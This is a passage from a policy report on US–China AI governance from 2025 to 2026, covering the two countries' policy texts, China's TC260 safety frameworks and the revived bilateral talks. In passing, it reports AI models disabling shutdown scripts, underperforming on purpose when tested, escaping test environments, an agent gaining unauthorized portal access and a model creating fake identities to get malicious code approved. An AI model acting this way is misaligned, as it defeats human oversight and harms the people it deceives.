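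Some of the plan's measures against China could also help verify an agreement with it. The White House wants to explore using location features on advanced chips to make sure they are not in countries of concern, and wants intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign frontier AI projects. Inspectors of a joint halt would need much the same information. But the White House intends these tools for enforcing export controls and watching rivals, and Beijing would have little reason to accept them on those terms.

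### The dangers compared with Biden's order

| | Biden's order, 2023 | America's AI Action Plan, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named; developers report tests on biological weapons; federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders | Named, with explosives added; CAISI tests models; a proposal for stricter screening, with enforcement |
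| Cyberattack | Named; developers report tests; cloud companies are to report foreign customers who train certain large models | Named; CAISI tests models; a new center shares warnings about threats; no new reporting duty for developers or cloud companies |
| Loss of control | Named as evasion of human control; developers report tests on self-replication | Not named; research on interpretability and control |
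| Work with rivals | Promised in one phrase | Absent |

The fear of biological weapons survived the change of administration best. The plan warns of "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules". Both administrations tried to stop such people through the companies that make DNA to order. Biden's order told agencies to require the researchers they fund to use suppliers that follow a federal screening framework, and suggested that a supplier's own attestation could serve as proof. The plan would apply its requirement to every institution that receives federal money for scientific research, and adds: "Create enforcement mechanisms for this requirement rather than relying on voluntary attestation." It also calls for DNA suppliers to share data to spot suspicious customers.

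Although the administration had mocked hand-wringing, its policy on screening was, on paper, tougher than its predecessor's. An engineered pathogen could spread to both the United States and China, whoever released it, so this is the kind of shared fear a halt trigger requires. But the plan mentions working only with "allies and partners" to spread the screening rules abroad.

The plan also still names cyberattack as a risk. It would set up a center for operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure to share warnings about AI-related threats, and it asks agencies to prepare for AI failures that disrupt essential services. It has no reporting requirement like the one Biden's order placed on developers and cloud companies. Cyberattack is a less promising basis for a halt than disease, because the US and Chinese governments both conduct cyber operations and would want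 to keep that ability.

Loss of control received the least attention. The plan does not mention models that deceive their overseers, evade human control or copy themselves. The closest passage is a section on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". The plan calls for the Pentagon's research agency to run a program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", and for academics to join a hackathon that tests models for, among other things, "use control".

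The plan's research is real safety research, which people who worry about losing control of AI have requested for years. But the justification has changed. The plan presents unpredictable models as a problem because they are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake, and says that understanding them better would let the United States use them more fully. Biden's order had treated a model's ability to escape human control as a security threat in itself. A government can fund the plan's research without concluding that any model is too dangerous to build.

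Neither 2025 document explains why it leaves out loss of control. The plan does call for deleting references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from an older federal guide to managing AI risk. None of the three dangers in Biden's definition is on that list. Officials may have stopped believing in loss of control, judged it too speculative for a near-term plan, or avoided it because the word "safety" had become associated with the other party.

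### Two speeches at the United Nations

In September 2025 the administration expressed both its hostility to global AI rules and its fear of biological weapons at the United Nations in New York. Trump told the General Assembly on 23 September that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He added that AI could do great good but could also be dangerous.

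A day later, at a Security Council debate on AI, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI. Eighteen months earlier, the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. That resolution created no central control, so Kratsios was not strictly rejecting it, but American diplomats had stopped arguing that the UN was a good place to agree on AI's risks.

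Trump's proposal is the more interesting of the two for a halt trigger. The convention has no inspection system, and both the United States and China belong to it, so a verification system that everyone could trust would need Beijing's trust. But the plan would use AI to carry out inspections, without providing for inspections of AI itself. Trump did not propose limits on models that could help someone design a pathogen, or explain how the system would work. The speech does show that a president committed to dominance could still propose joint enforcement against a danger he took seriously, in front of the organization his advisers distrusted.

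### Did the fear go, or the willingness to act on it?

The evidence from 2025 suggests that the new administration still feared biological weapons and cyberattack, though it may not have feared loss of control, which disappeared from the list of dangers. Vance's speech and the institute's new name are consistent with a general lack of fear, but the biosecurity proposals are not. Stricter DNA screening would burden laboratories and suppliers, and politicians seldom propose new burdens over a danger they consider imaginary.

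The other reading is that officials were still afraid but no longer wanted to work with China on those fears. The plan's chip controls and its section on Chinese influence support this. But the drop in interest in working with China was smaller than it appears, since Biden's order gave the subject one phrase and his government kept tightening chip controls while it talked to Beijing. Trump's proposal on biological weapons also counts against this reading, as do the 2026 summits, at which his government agreed to talk to China about AI.

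After 2025, Washington was much less willing to burden its AI developers for the sake of safety, a domestic change that both readings leave out and that may matter more. The plan proposes duties for federal agencies, research institutions and DNA suppliers, but treats developers as partners. It directs agencies to consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome AI rules. It also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled afterward, though it leaves that decision to the developer. Because a halt trigger would place its whole burden on these companies, an administration could refuse one for that reason even if it shared all of Beijing's fears.

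The texts may not show what officials believed, because officials wrote them largely for Americans. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, holds a collection of industry praise for the plan, in which Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, praises its focus on AI's benefits. Biden's order also addressed audiences at home, with long passages on labor unions and civil rights. Some of the differences between the two documents therefore reflect differences between the two presidents' supporters. The documents also differ in legal force, since Biden's order gave agencies instructions with deadlines, while the plan lists recommended actions. Its tougher language on DNA screening was therefore not yet a tougher rule. A public plan also would not reveal what intelligence agencies were telling the president about dangerous models.

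The texts are better evidence of which dangers an administration could keep naming after a change of government. If Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima on a halt trigger based on models that evade human control, its justification would have disappeared from American policy texts within eight months. The justification for a trigger based on biological weapons would have remained, but the new government did not want to restrain its own developers.

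That reluctance later partly eased. The executive order of June 2026 sought voluntary government oversight of frontier models, and some of its tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

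## Chinese official texts since 2025: the Global AI Governance Action Plan and after

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published America's AI Action Plan, China released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). It has 13 points, most of them about building AI and spreading it to poorer countries. One point is about safety, but it does not mention loss of control. Chinese officials wrote about that danger elsewhere, mostly in technical documents with less authority, and Xi Jinping raised it in a public speech in July 2026.

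### Thirteen points, one of them on safety

The Action Plan came out at the World AI Conference, which the Chinese government sponsors every year in Shanghai. It calls on "all parties" to act but is not an agreement between them, so it reaches none of the four levels of commitment.

| Theme | Points | What the plan asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building and using AI | 1–6 and 9 | Faster infrastructure, fewer technology barriers, AI in industry and public services, open-source sharing, better data |
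| Help for poorer countries | 12 | Joint laboratories, training programs, shared infrastructure and data |
| Energy and the environment | 7 | Efficiency standards, low-power chips |
| Standards and forums | 8, 11 and 13 | Common technical standards, the UN as main channel, dialogue among companies and think tanks |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response and related measures |

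Eight of the 13 points are therefore mainly about developing AI or helping others to do so. Like point 12, points 4 and 11 address poorer countries. Point 4 offers the Global South support with infrastructure, and point 11 makes closing the digital divide a goal of work at the UN. The "technology barriers" in point 2 probably include American chip controls. Premier Li Qiang complained at the conference about a shortage of AI chips, according to *China calls for global AI cooperation*, a news report archived by News Sniffer.

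Point 12 suggests that leading AI countries build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which could matter for a halt trigger. Under such an arrangement, one country would presumably accept another's test results. The United States and China would need something similar if a Chinese test were ever to stop American training runs. But the phrase appears in a list of ways to help developing countries, between joint laboratories and training courses, and the text does not explain it.

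### Point 10, clause by clause

Point 10 is six sentences long. Its main clauses come close to several parts of a halt trigger without forming one.

- Risk assessment should be "timely" and lead to targeted responses and a widely recognized safety framework. The drafters do not specify which risks they mean or who would judge them.
- Tiered management means sorting AI systems by type and degree of risk and treating the riskiest most strictly. A halt could be the top tier of such a scheme, but the plan only asks parties to explore the approach and defines no tiers.
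- Testing is the clause a halt trigger depends on most. The plan proposes "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", with no capability for testers to look for.
- Information sharing covers AI risks and threats. It is unclear whether a government would have to report a dangerous result in a model built by one of its own companies, which is what a rival would most want to know.
- Emergency response deals with incidents that have already happened, whereas a halt trigger is supposed to prevent them. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, followed up in September 2025 with guidelines that classify and grade AI incidents. They do not explicitly address frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes.
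- Traceability means being able to trace what an AI service has done, so as to prevent misuse. This would help investigators find a person who abuses AI, but it offers less protection against a system that acts on its own.

The other clauses concern data security, safety research and platforms for sharing good practice.

None of the plan's 13 points names a catastrophic capability such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication or deception. The closest the plan comes to mentioning loss of control is the word "controllability", which appears twice in the preamble without any indication of who might lose control of what. It sets no red line or threshold and never suggests a halt.

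China had accepted stronger language at Bletchley less than two years earlier. In July 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, also warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wanted to ensure that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". The omission two years later may have more to do with the audience than with a change of mind, because governments with little AI of their own have more reason to welcome data centers than warnings about models they cannot build.

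### From a UN institution to one in Shanghai

The Action Plan builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In the passages MIRI quotes, Beijing supported discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The Action Plan backs a UN scientific panel and a UN global dialogue, which can study and discuss AI, but it does not call for a UN body to govern it.

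The plan makes the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance. Taken literally, that would be awkward for a deal between two powers. A halt trigger needs at least Washington and Beijing to sign, while UN negotiations would bring in many governments that want access to AI and might see a halt as an attempt to keep them behind. Washington also rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council two months after the plan appeared. China could object to foreign inspectors by citing the plan, which twice stresses respect for national sovereignty.

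The phrase "main channel" has not kept Beijing from bilateral talks, however. Chinese officials used it in their account of the Geneva talks with Washington, and they agreed to another dialogue in 2026. It seems to express a preference about where general rules are made, and the two governments could still reach a deal by themselves and then take it to the UN for approval.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported. Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). For a year, no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation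 Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) points out. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO's aims in general terms, such as cooperation, global governance, and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The description does not suggest that WAICO could test models or stop training. The United States is not a member, so WAICO could not run a US–China halt trigger even with those powers, though it might one day help persuade its members to respect one.

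The cooperation plan that Chinese ministries released the day after the signing has much the same priorities as the 2025 plan. Its eight areas include data, computing power, open-source development and digital talent, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### The standards committee's frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that TC260 has revised every September since 2024, contains much more about loss of control. Version 1.0 covered flaws in the technology, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society. It already mentioned help with nuclear or biochemical weapons and, as an extreme scenario, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

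Version 2.0 of the framework appeared on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan, and went much further. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning that future AI might make a sudden leap, acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Version 2.0 also added preventing loss of control to the framework's governing principles. The scientists' Beijing red lines also include self-copying and power seeking.

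*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the remedies. Under these, developers should keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and "extreme situations" may call for circuit breakers and "one-click control". These emergency controls are the closest any of these Chinese texts comes to providing for a halt, but a circuit breaker shuts down one misbehaving system and does not stop anyone from training the next.

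The drafters of an earlier Chinese standard had removed its reference to chemical and biological weapons, but Version 2.0 discusses how extremists might use AI to design and make them. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training includes such knowledge.

The framework has much less authority than its subject matter suggests. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, guided the work, and experts from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. But the official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, classes version 2.0 as a technical document of a standards committee. It is not a law, and it does not represent China's position abroad as a foreign ministry text does. The committee could remove the passage on loss of control in any September update without breaking a promise to another government.

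Within China, though, a standards document may have more effect than a diplomatic one. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), TC260 published a draft list in January 2025 of 24 current and future standards for putting version 1.0 into practice, including planned standards on loss of control and AI agents. By October, standards on labeling AI-generated content were in force. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would.

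Sheehan and Singer also conclude that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese readers. One reason is that the committee released it during a national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. That makes it better evidence of what Chinese officials and experts fear, since they had less reason to impress foreigners. For the same reason, it is not an offer to Washington, and Sheehan and Singer do not think it lays the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

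Version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moves from future dangers to reported ones: models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately underperformed when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 also wants to study "consensus norms" for catastrophic AI risks, which is a small step toward agreed limits. The same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. A Chinese legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow, though it is not mandatory.

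Both revisions thus kept loss of control and gave it more space. This is modest evidence that the concern is durable, because the same leader was in power throughout and nobody had to give anything up.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO signing. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a closed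 Politburo session in January, but in reference to future technologies in general.

The sentence about loss of control matters because Xi said it, but it came near the end of a speech that had many other purposes. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programs over five years, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 of them. Right after the line on human control, he asked his audience to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls. He did not propose a limit on AI training or describe a capability that would justify one.

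Two months later TC260 put Xi's words into version 3.0. Its principle on loss of control repeats his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and in the preface the committee promises to answer the four questions he had asked about AI. The idea itself had passed from the committee to Xi, since the committee was writing about loss of control before he did so in public. His endorsement probably protects the wording for now, but the committee adopted his language within two months and could drop it just as fast if he changed his mind.

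### "Safe" and "controllable" in two capitals

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The official English version of Xi's speech has "secure and controllable" in one place and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. The word's breadth affects what counts as a risk, and American chip policy is an AI safety problem in the Chinese framework. TC260's list of dangers for version 3.0 includes models that deceive their testers, models that produce illegal content, and "certain countries" that cut off the supply of chips and software through export controls.

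American officials now prefer to speak of national security, and the two countries' terms lead to opposite judgments of the same model. China's binding AI rules have mainly concerned political content, as Sheehan and Singer note, so a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects is safer by Beijing's standards, while CAISI, the American testing center, considers that avoidance censorship.

"Controllable" is just as ambiguous. Arcesati observes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is narrower and probably means AI systems behaving uncontrollably, but Arcesati is not convinced that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way AI safety researchers do. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader worry about preserving human judgment and power.

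If a trigger took effect when AI "ceases to be safe and controllable", each government could invoke it, or refuse to, for reasons the other found absurd. Drafters would do better to describe behavior, such as a model disabling its own shutdown script. TC260 now describes incidents of that kind, and an American engineer would recognize them without having to agree on what "controllable" means.

### Growing fear or a bid for influence

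China's attention to extreme risks could reflect real alarm, but it could also be a way to win friends and set rules while Washington steps back from international AI governance.

Some of the best evidence that Chinese officials are alarmed about AI comes from texts with little diplomatic use. In February 2025, Concordia AI reported, the Chinese government added AI safety to the dangers monitored under its national emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. The TC260 frameworks also suggest alarm, as does Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025, although he was addressing foreigners. Ding called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", Chinese officials' term for an obvious danger that people neglect. According to Concordia AI, senior officials rarely apply the term to a specific risk, and concrete action has accompanied its use in finance.

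The Communist Party also has a clear reason to fear AI, because a system that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an aggregator's summary of press reports, describes planned Chinese standards partly in terms of that danger but gives no timetable.

The case that China is seeking influence rests mainly on the texts it wrote for foreigners. Li warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, days after Washington announced that it aimed for dominance. Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, sees a decade-long contest over whose AI the developing world uses and who sets the rules. In the DigiChina collection, Schaefer describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, but doubts that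 it will have much influence until a broader range of countries joins.

Beijing took up AI safety before Trump returned to office, so it was not simply filling a gap he left. Zhang's remark about a stop button, Xi's 2023 initiative and version 1.0 of the framework all date from Biden's presidency. China already wanted a larger part in making AI rules, and its experts were already writing about loss of control. Washington's later withdrawal made the diplomatic effort more attractive, and better AI models made the fear of losing control more concrete.

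The two motives can also support each other. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged. As those models approach the frontier, Lu argues, a country that wants to lead has to address dangers that foreigners care about. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

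The domestic texts suggest that the concern is sincere, but they don't show that it ranks high. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that Chinese leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but had not made up their minds about it.

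China's wish for influence may make its language about human control more durable, since Beijing can keep using it while other governments welcome it. But the same wish could work against a halt. China attracts partners by offering cheap, downloadable open models, along with training and computing power, and a stop to frontier training would in time make that offer less valuable.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Chinese officials may have distrusted the proposal because it came from an American executive whose company was ahead of its Chinese rivals. But in the same month TC260 was asking whether AI's development might outpace human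 control, so the Chinese government could voice that fear and still reject a coordinated slowdown.

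## The diplomatic record from 2024 to 2026: talks that stopped and restarted

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and their second in New York in September 2026. In the 28 months between, the US presidency changed parties, the two countries fought a trade war, and AI models became much better at breaking into computers. The talks resumed under Trump, whose government had turned away from AI safety the year before.

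### The freeze

The freeze began under Biden, so Trump's return can explain only why it lasted. The White House called the Geneva discussion candid and constructive, but the two governments held no second round in Biden's remaining eight months in office, even though he and Xi met in Lima during that time. Brookings, like Singer, links the stall to who attended, and recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts.

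Trade dominated US-China diplomacy in 2025. Tariffs briefly rose into triple digits before the two countries reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, late in the year, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Busan meeting did not restart the AI talks.

Unofficial meetings continued. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a session where experts worked through scenarios involving inconsistent AI behavior and threats from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, starting from what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima. Threats from non-state actors later became the American reason for official talks, though that does not prove officials learned anything from the experts.

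During the freeze, the two countries fell back from the second level of commitment to the first. Neither withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration, but they stopped holding formal talks about the dangers it named.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations. The model alarmed governments, and some of their concerns fit the definition of a shared fear. Banks, hospitals and power grids in the US and China depend on much of the same software, so a criminal group with a model like Mythos could threaten either country, regardless of which one had built the model.

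The two governments otherwise had different reasons for alarm. Beijing had reason to worry about what American intelligence agencies could do with an American model, and Washington about how soon a Chinese company would match it.

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments wanted to keep the most powerful AI models away from non-state actors. In answer to a question on 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to government talks on AI. His statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentions developing AI and improving its governance but does not name any danger. The two governments had therefore agreed to return to the second level, but only the American side had said what it feared.

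Bessent's aim is also a poor basis for a halt, because a government can keep a model away from criminals by guarding its weights and screening its users while its own companies go on training stronger ones. The logic is similar to that of nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries that have the weapon agree that others should not get it. Such an arrangement would also be awkward for both governments, because criminals can download open-weight models, which China promotes abroad and America's AI Action Plan encourages companies to release.

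The summit was vague on larger matters. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents its outcomes as good for business and consumers. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares their readouts and finds that they meant different things by it. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reports few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure what the newly announced channels would achieve.

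One practical change to come out of Beijing was that the two countries' trade negotiating teams were now coordinating AI matters, according to analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, who cited Reuters. Diplomats and technology officials had run the Geneva talks. The analysts thought the change made sense because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel. They also expected the talks to lean toward trade and to cover export controls along with the governance of models. Brookings would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks, so that they deal only with shared technical risks.

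### Washington restrains its own companies

In June 2026 the Trump administration held back American models, a step its 2025 plan gave little reason to expect. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

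This is better evidence of fear than any declaration, because it cost American companies money and delayed them in a race the government says it wants to win. It also shows that the government can quickly stop the distribution of a frontier model under existing powers, which an administration that wanted to honor a halt trigger could build on.

The June measures still differ from a halt. They applied to models that companies had already trained, and training continued. In Anthropic's case, they lasted less than three weeks. Export controls restrict who abroad may obtain a technology, so they suit a fear of foreign or criminal users better than a fear that a model will escape everyone's control. Washington also acted alone and did not ask Beijing to do the same, so the episode does not fit any of the four levels.

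The new system is also hard for outsiders to judge. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration is withholding information about it. Chinese officials could hardly rely on American testing as part of a joint trigger if the American public could not find out how it worked.

A government can also want talks without being very afraid. In July, former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That would be a sensible reason to attend, and it would survive a change of president because every administration wants to know what its rival is doing, but it doesn't give either government a reason to stop training.

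### The trade negotiators take up AI

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the governments planned to discuss the risks of frontier models before Xi's visit to Washington. These would be the first such talks under Trump. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda as well. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying US models through distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

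In the weeks before the summit, a resignation at Anthropic and calls from the heads of several AI companies for stricter regulation made the risks of AI a public controversy in the United States. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of using warnings about AI to help the United States. A halt trigger would have to overcome each country's suspicion that slowing down was the other's trick, and that suspicion would be strongest in the country that was behind when the trigger took effect.

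Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, topped the agenda, and Washington was also pressing for rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) also reported that they discussed a channel for AI concerns. Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing".

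Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during the mechanism's eighth round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) leads with the news, but its summary of the ministry's briefing includes only one sentence on AI, after tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. The meeting ended the freeze and returned the two governments to the second level.

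### One agreement in two texts

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) contain almost the same passages on AI. This is unusual, because the two governments' readouts of the Woodside and Geneva meetings diverged.

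| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
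| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry still called it AI. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments intend to discuss systems far beyond human ability specifically. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but it could matter a good deal in a halt trigger, because a later administration could argue that an obligation about "super intelligence" had never applied to the models then in use.

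The 2026 wording is also less specific than Bletchley's. Both governments accepted language about cybersecurity, biotechnology and control in 2023, but in 2026 they agreed to exchange views on risks that neither of the 2026 texts names. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi reported that the two presidents had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That is close to Bessent's concern about non-state actors, though Beijing could also count American cyber operations as misuse. Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but the agreed text does not include the phrase.

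The diplomacy had gained an institution since 2023 but lost some of its content. The institution may matter more for durability, because the two governments can use regular meetings to add content later. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), which quotes him, also reports a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

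But the institution depends heavily on trade and on a few people. The presidents extended the trade truce by only two months, and if it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would be fighting over tariffs. Wang Yi called the two presidents' interactions the "most valuable strategic asset" in the relationship, but Trump will leave office in January 2029. Bessent could leave sooner, and the Chinese leadership changes of 2027 and 2028 could remove He Lifeng.

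Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set a limit on the talks almost at once, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A two-country trigger is not global governance in the usual sense, but he also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and an opponent in Washington could easily apply that label to a duty to stop training.

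### What counts as an incident

Neither government has defined which incidents it wants a channel for. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan, but each government decides for itself what threatens its security.

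Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how much this leaves undecided. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. ChinaTechNews describes both. An American official could reasonably have left the first case to OpenAI and Australia, and the second to Anthropic. A Chinese official might have wanted a warning about both, because Chinese developers could soon see the same behavior in their own models.

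A halt trigger would often depend on a test result rather than a harmful incident. Suppose a model in an American laboratory passes the self-copying test described earlier, inside a sealed environment, and nobody is harmed. A trigger should work in this case, but this is also when a government has most reason to keep quiet, since its rival would learn from a report how advanced the model is and perhaps where its safeguards are weak. A channel for reporting incidents is therefore easier to agree on than a duty to report test results, but much less useful for stopping anything in time.

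The channel still has some value for a future trigger. If an AI system spread across servers in both countries, officials would need to know quickly whether the other government had launched it on purpose. In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that either side could use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) that he also said the talks should protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings.

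The governments have promised to build a line, but neither has promised to use it, and Beijing has ignored crisis lines before. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert. The line therefore stays at the second level. It would reach the third if both governments promised to report the same defined set of events.

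### The missing record of the November round

It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place. Sputnik's English headline on Bessent's speech, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), suggests that it had begun by 11 November. In the agency's Chinese report, Bessent says that the two sides had started working on a new round, which could mean preparations. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Bessent gave a long television interview about the Shenzhen summit on 20 November, and the Reuters account of it does not mention a separate AI session.

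The two governments may have met without publicity, or they may count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange. If the round slipped into December, a delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence about durability. It would be more worrying if the talks were held only when the presidents met, because four meetings between Trump and Xi in one year is exceptional.

### Shenzhen: three accounts and no joint text

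Trump and Xi discussed AI again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The public heard three different accounts of their conversation.

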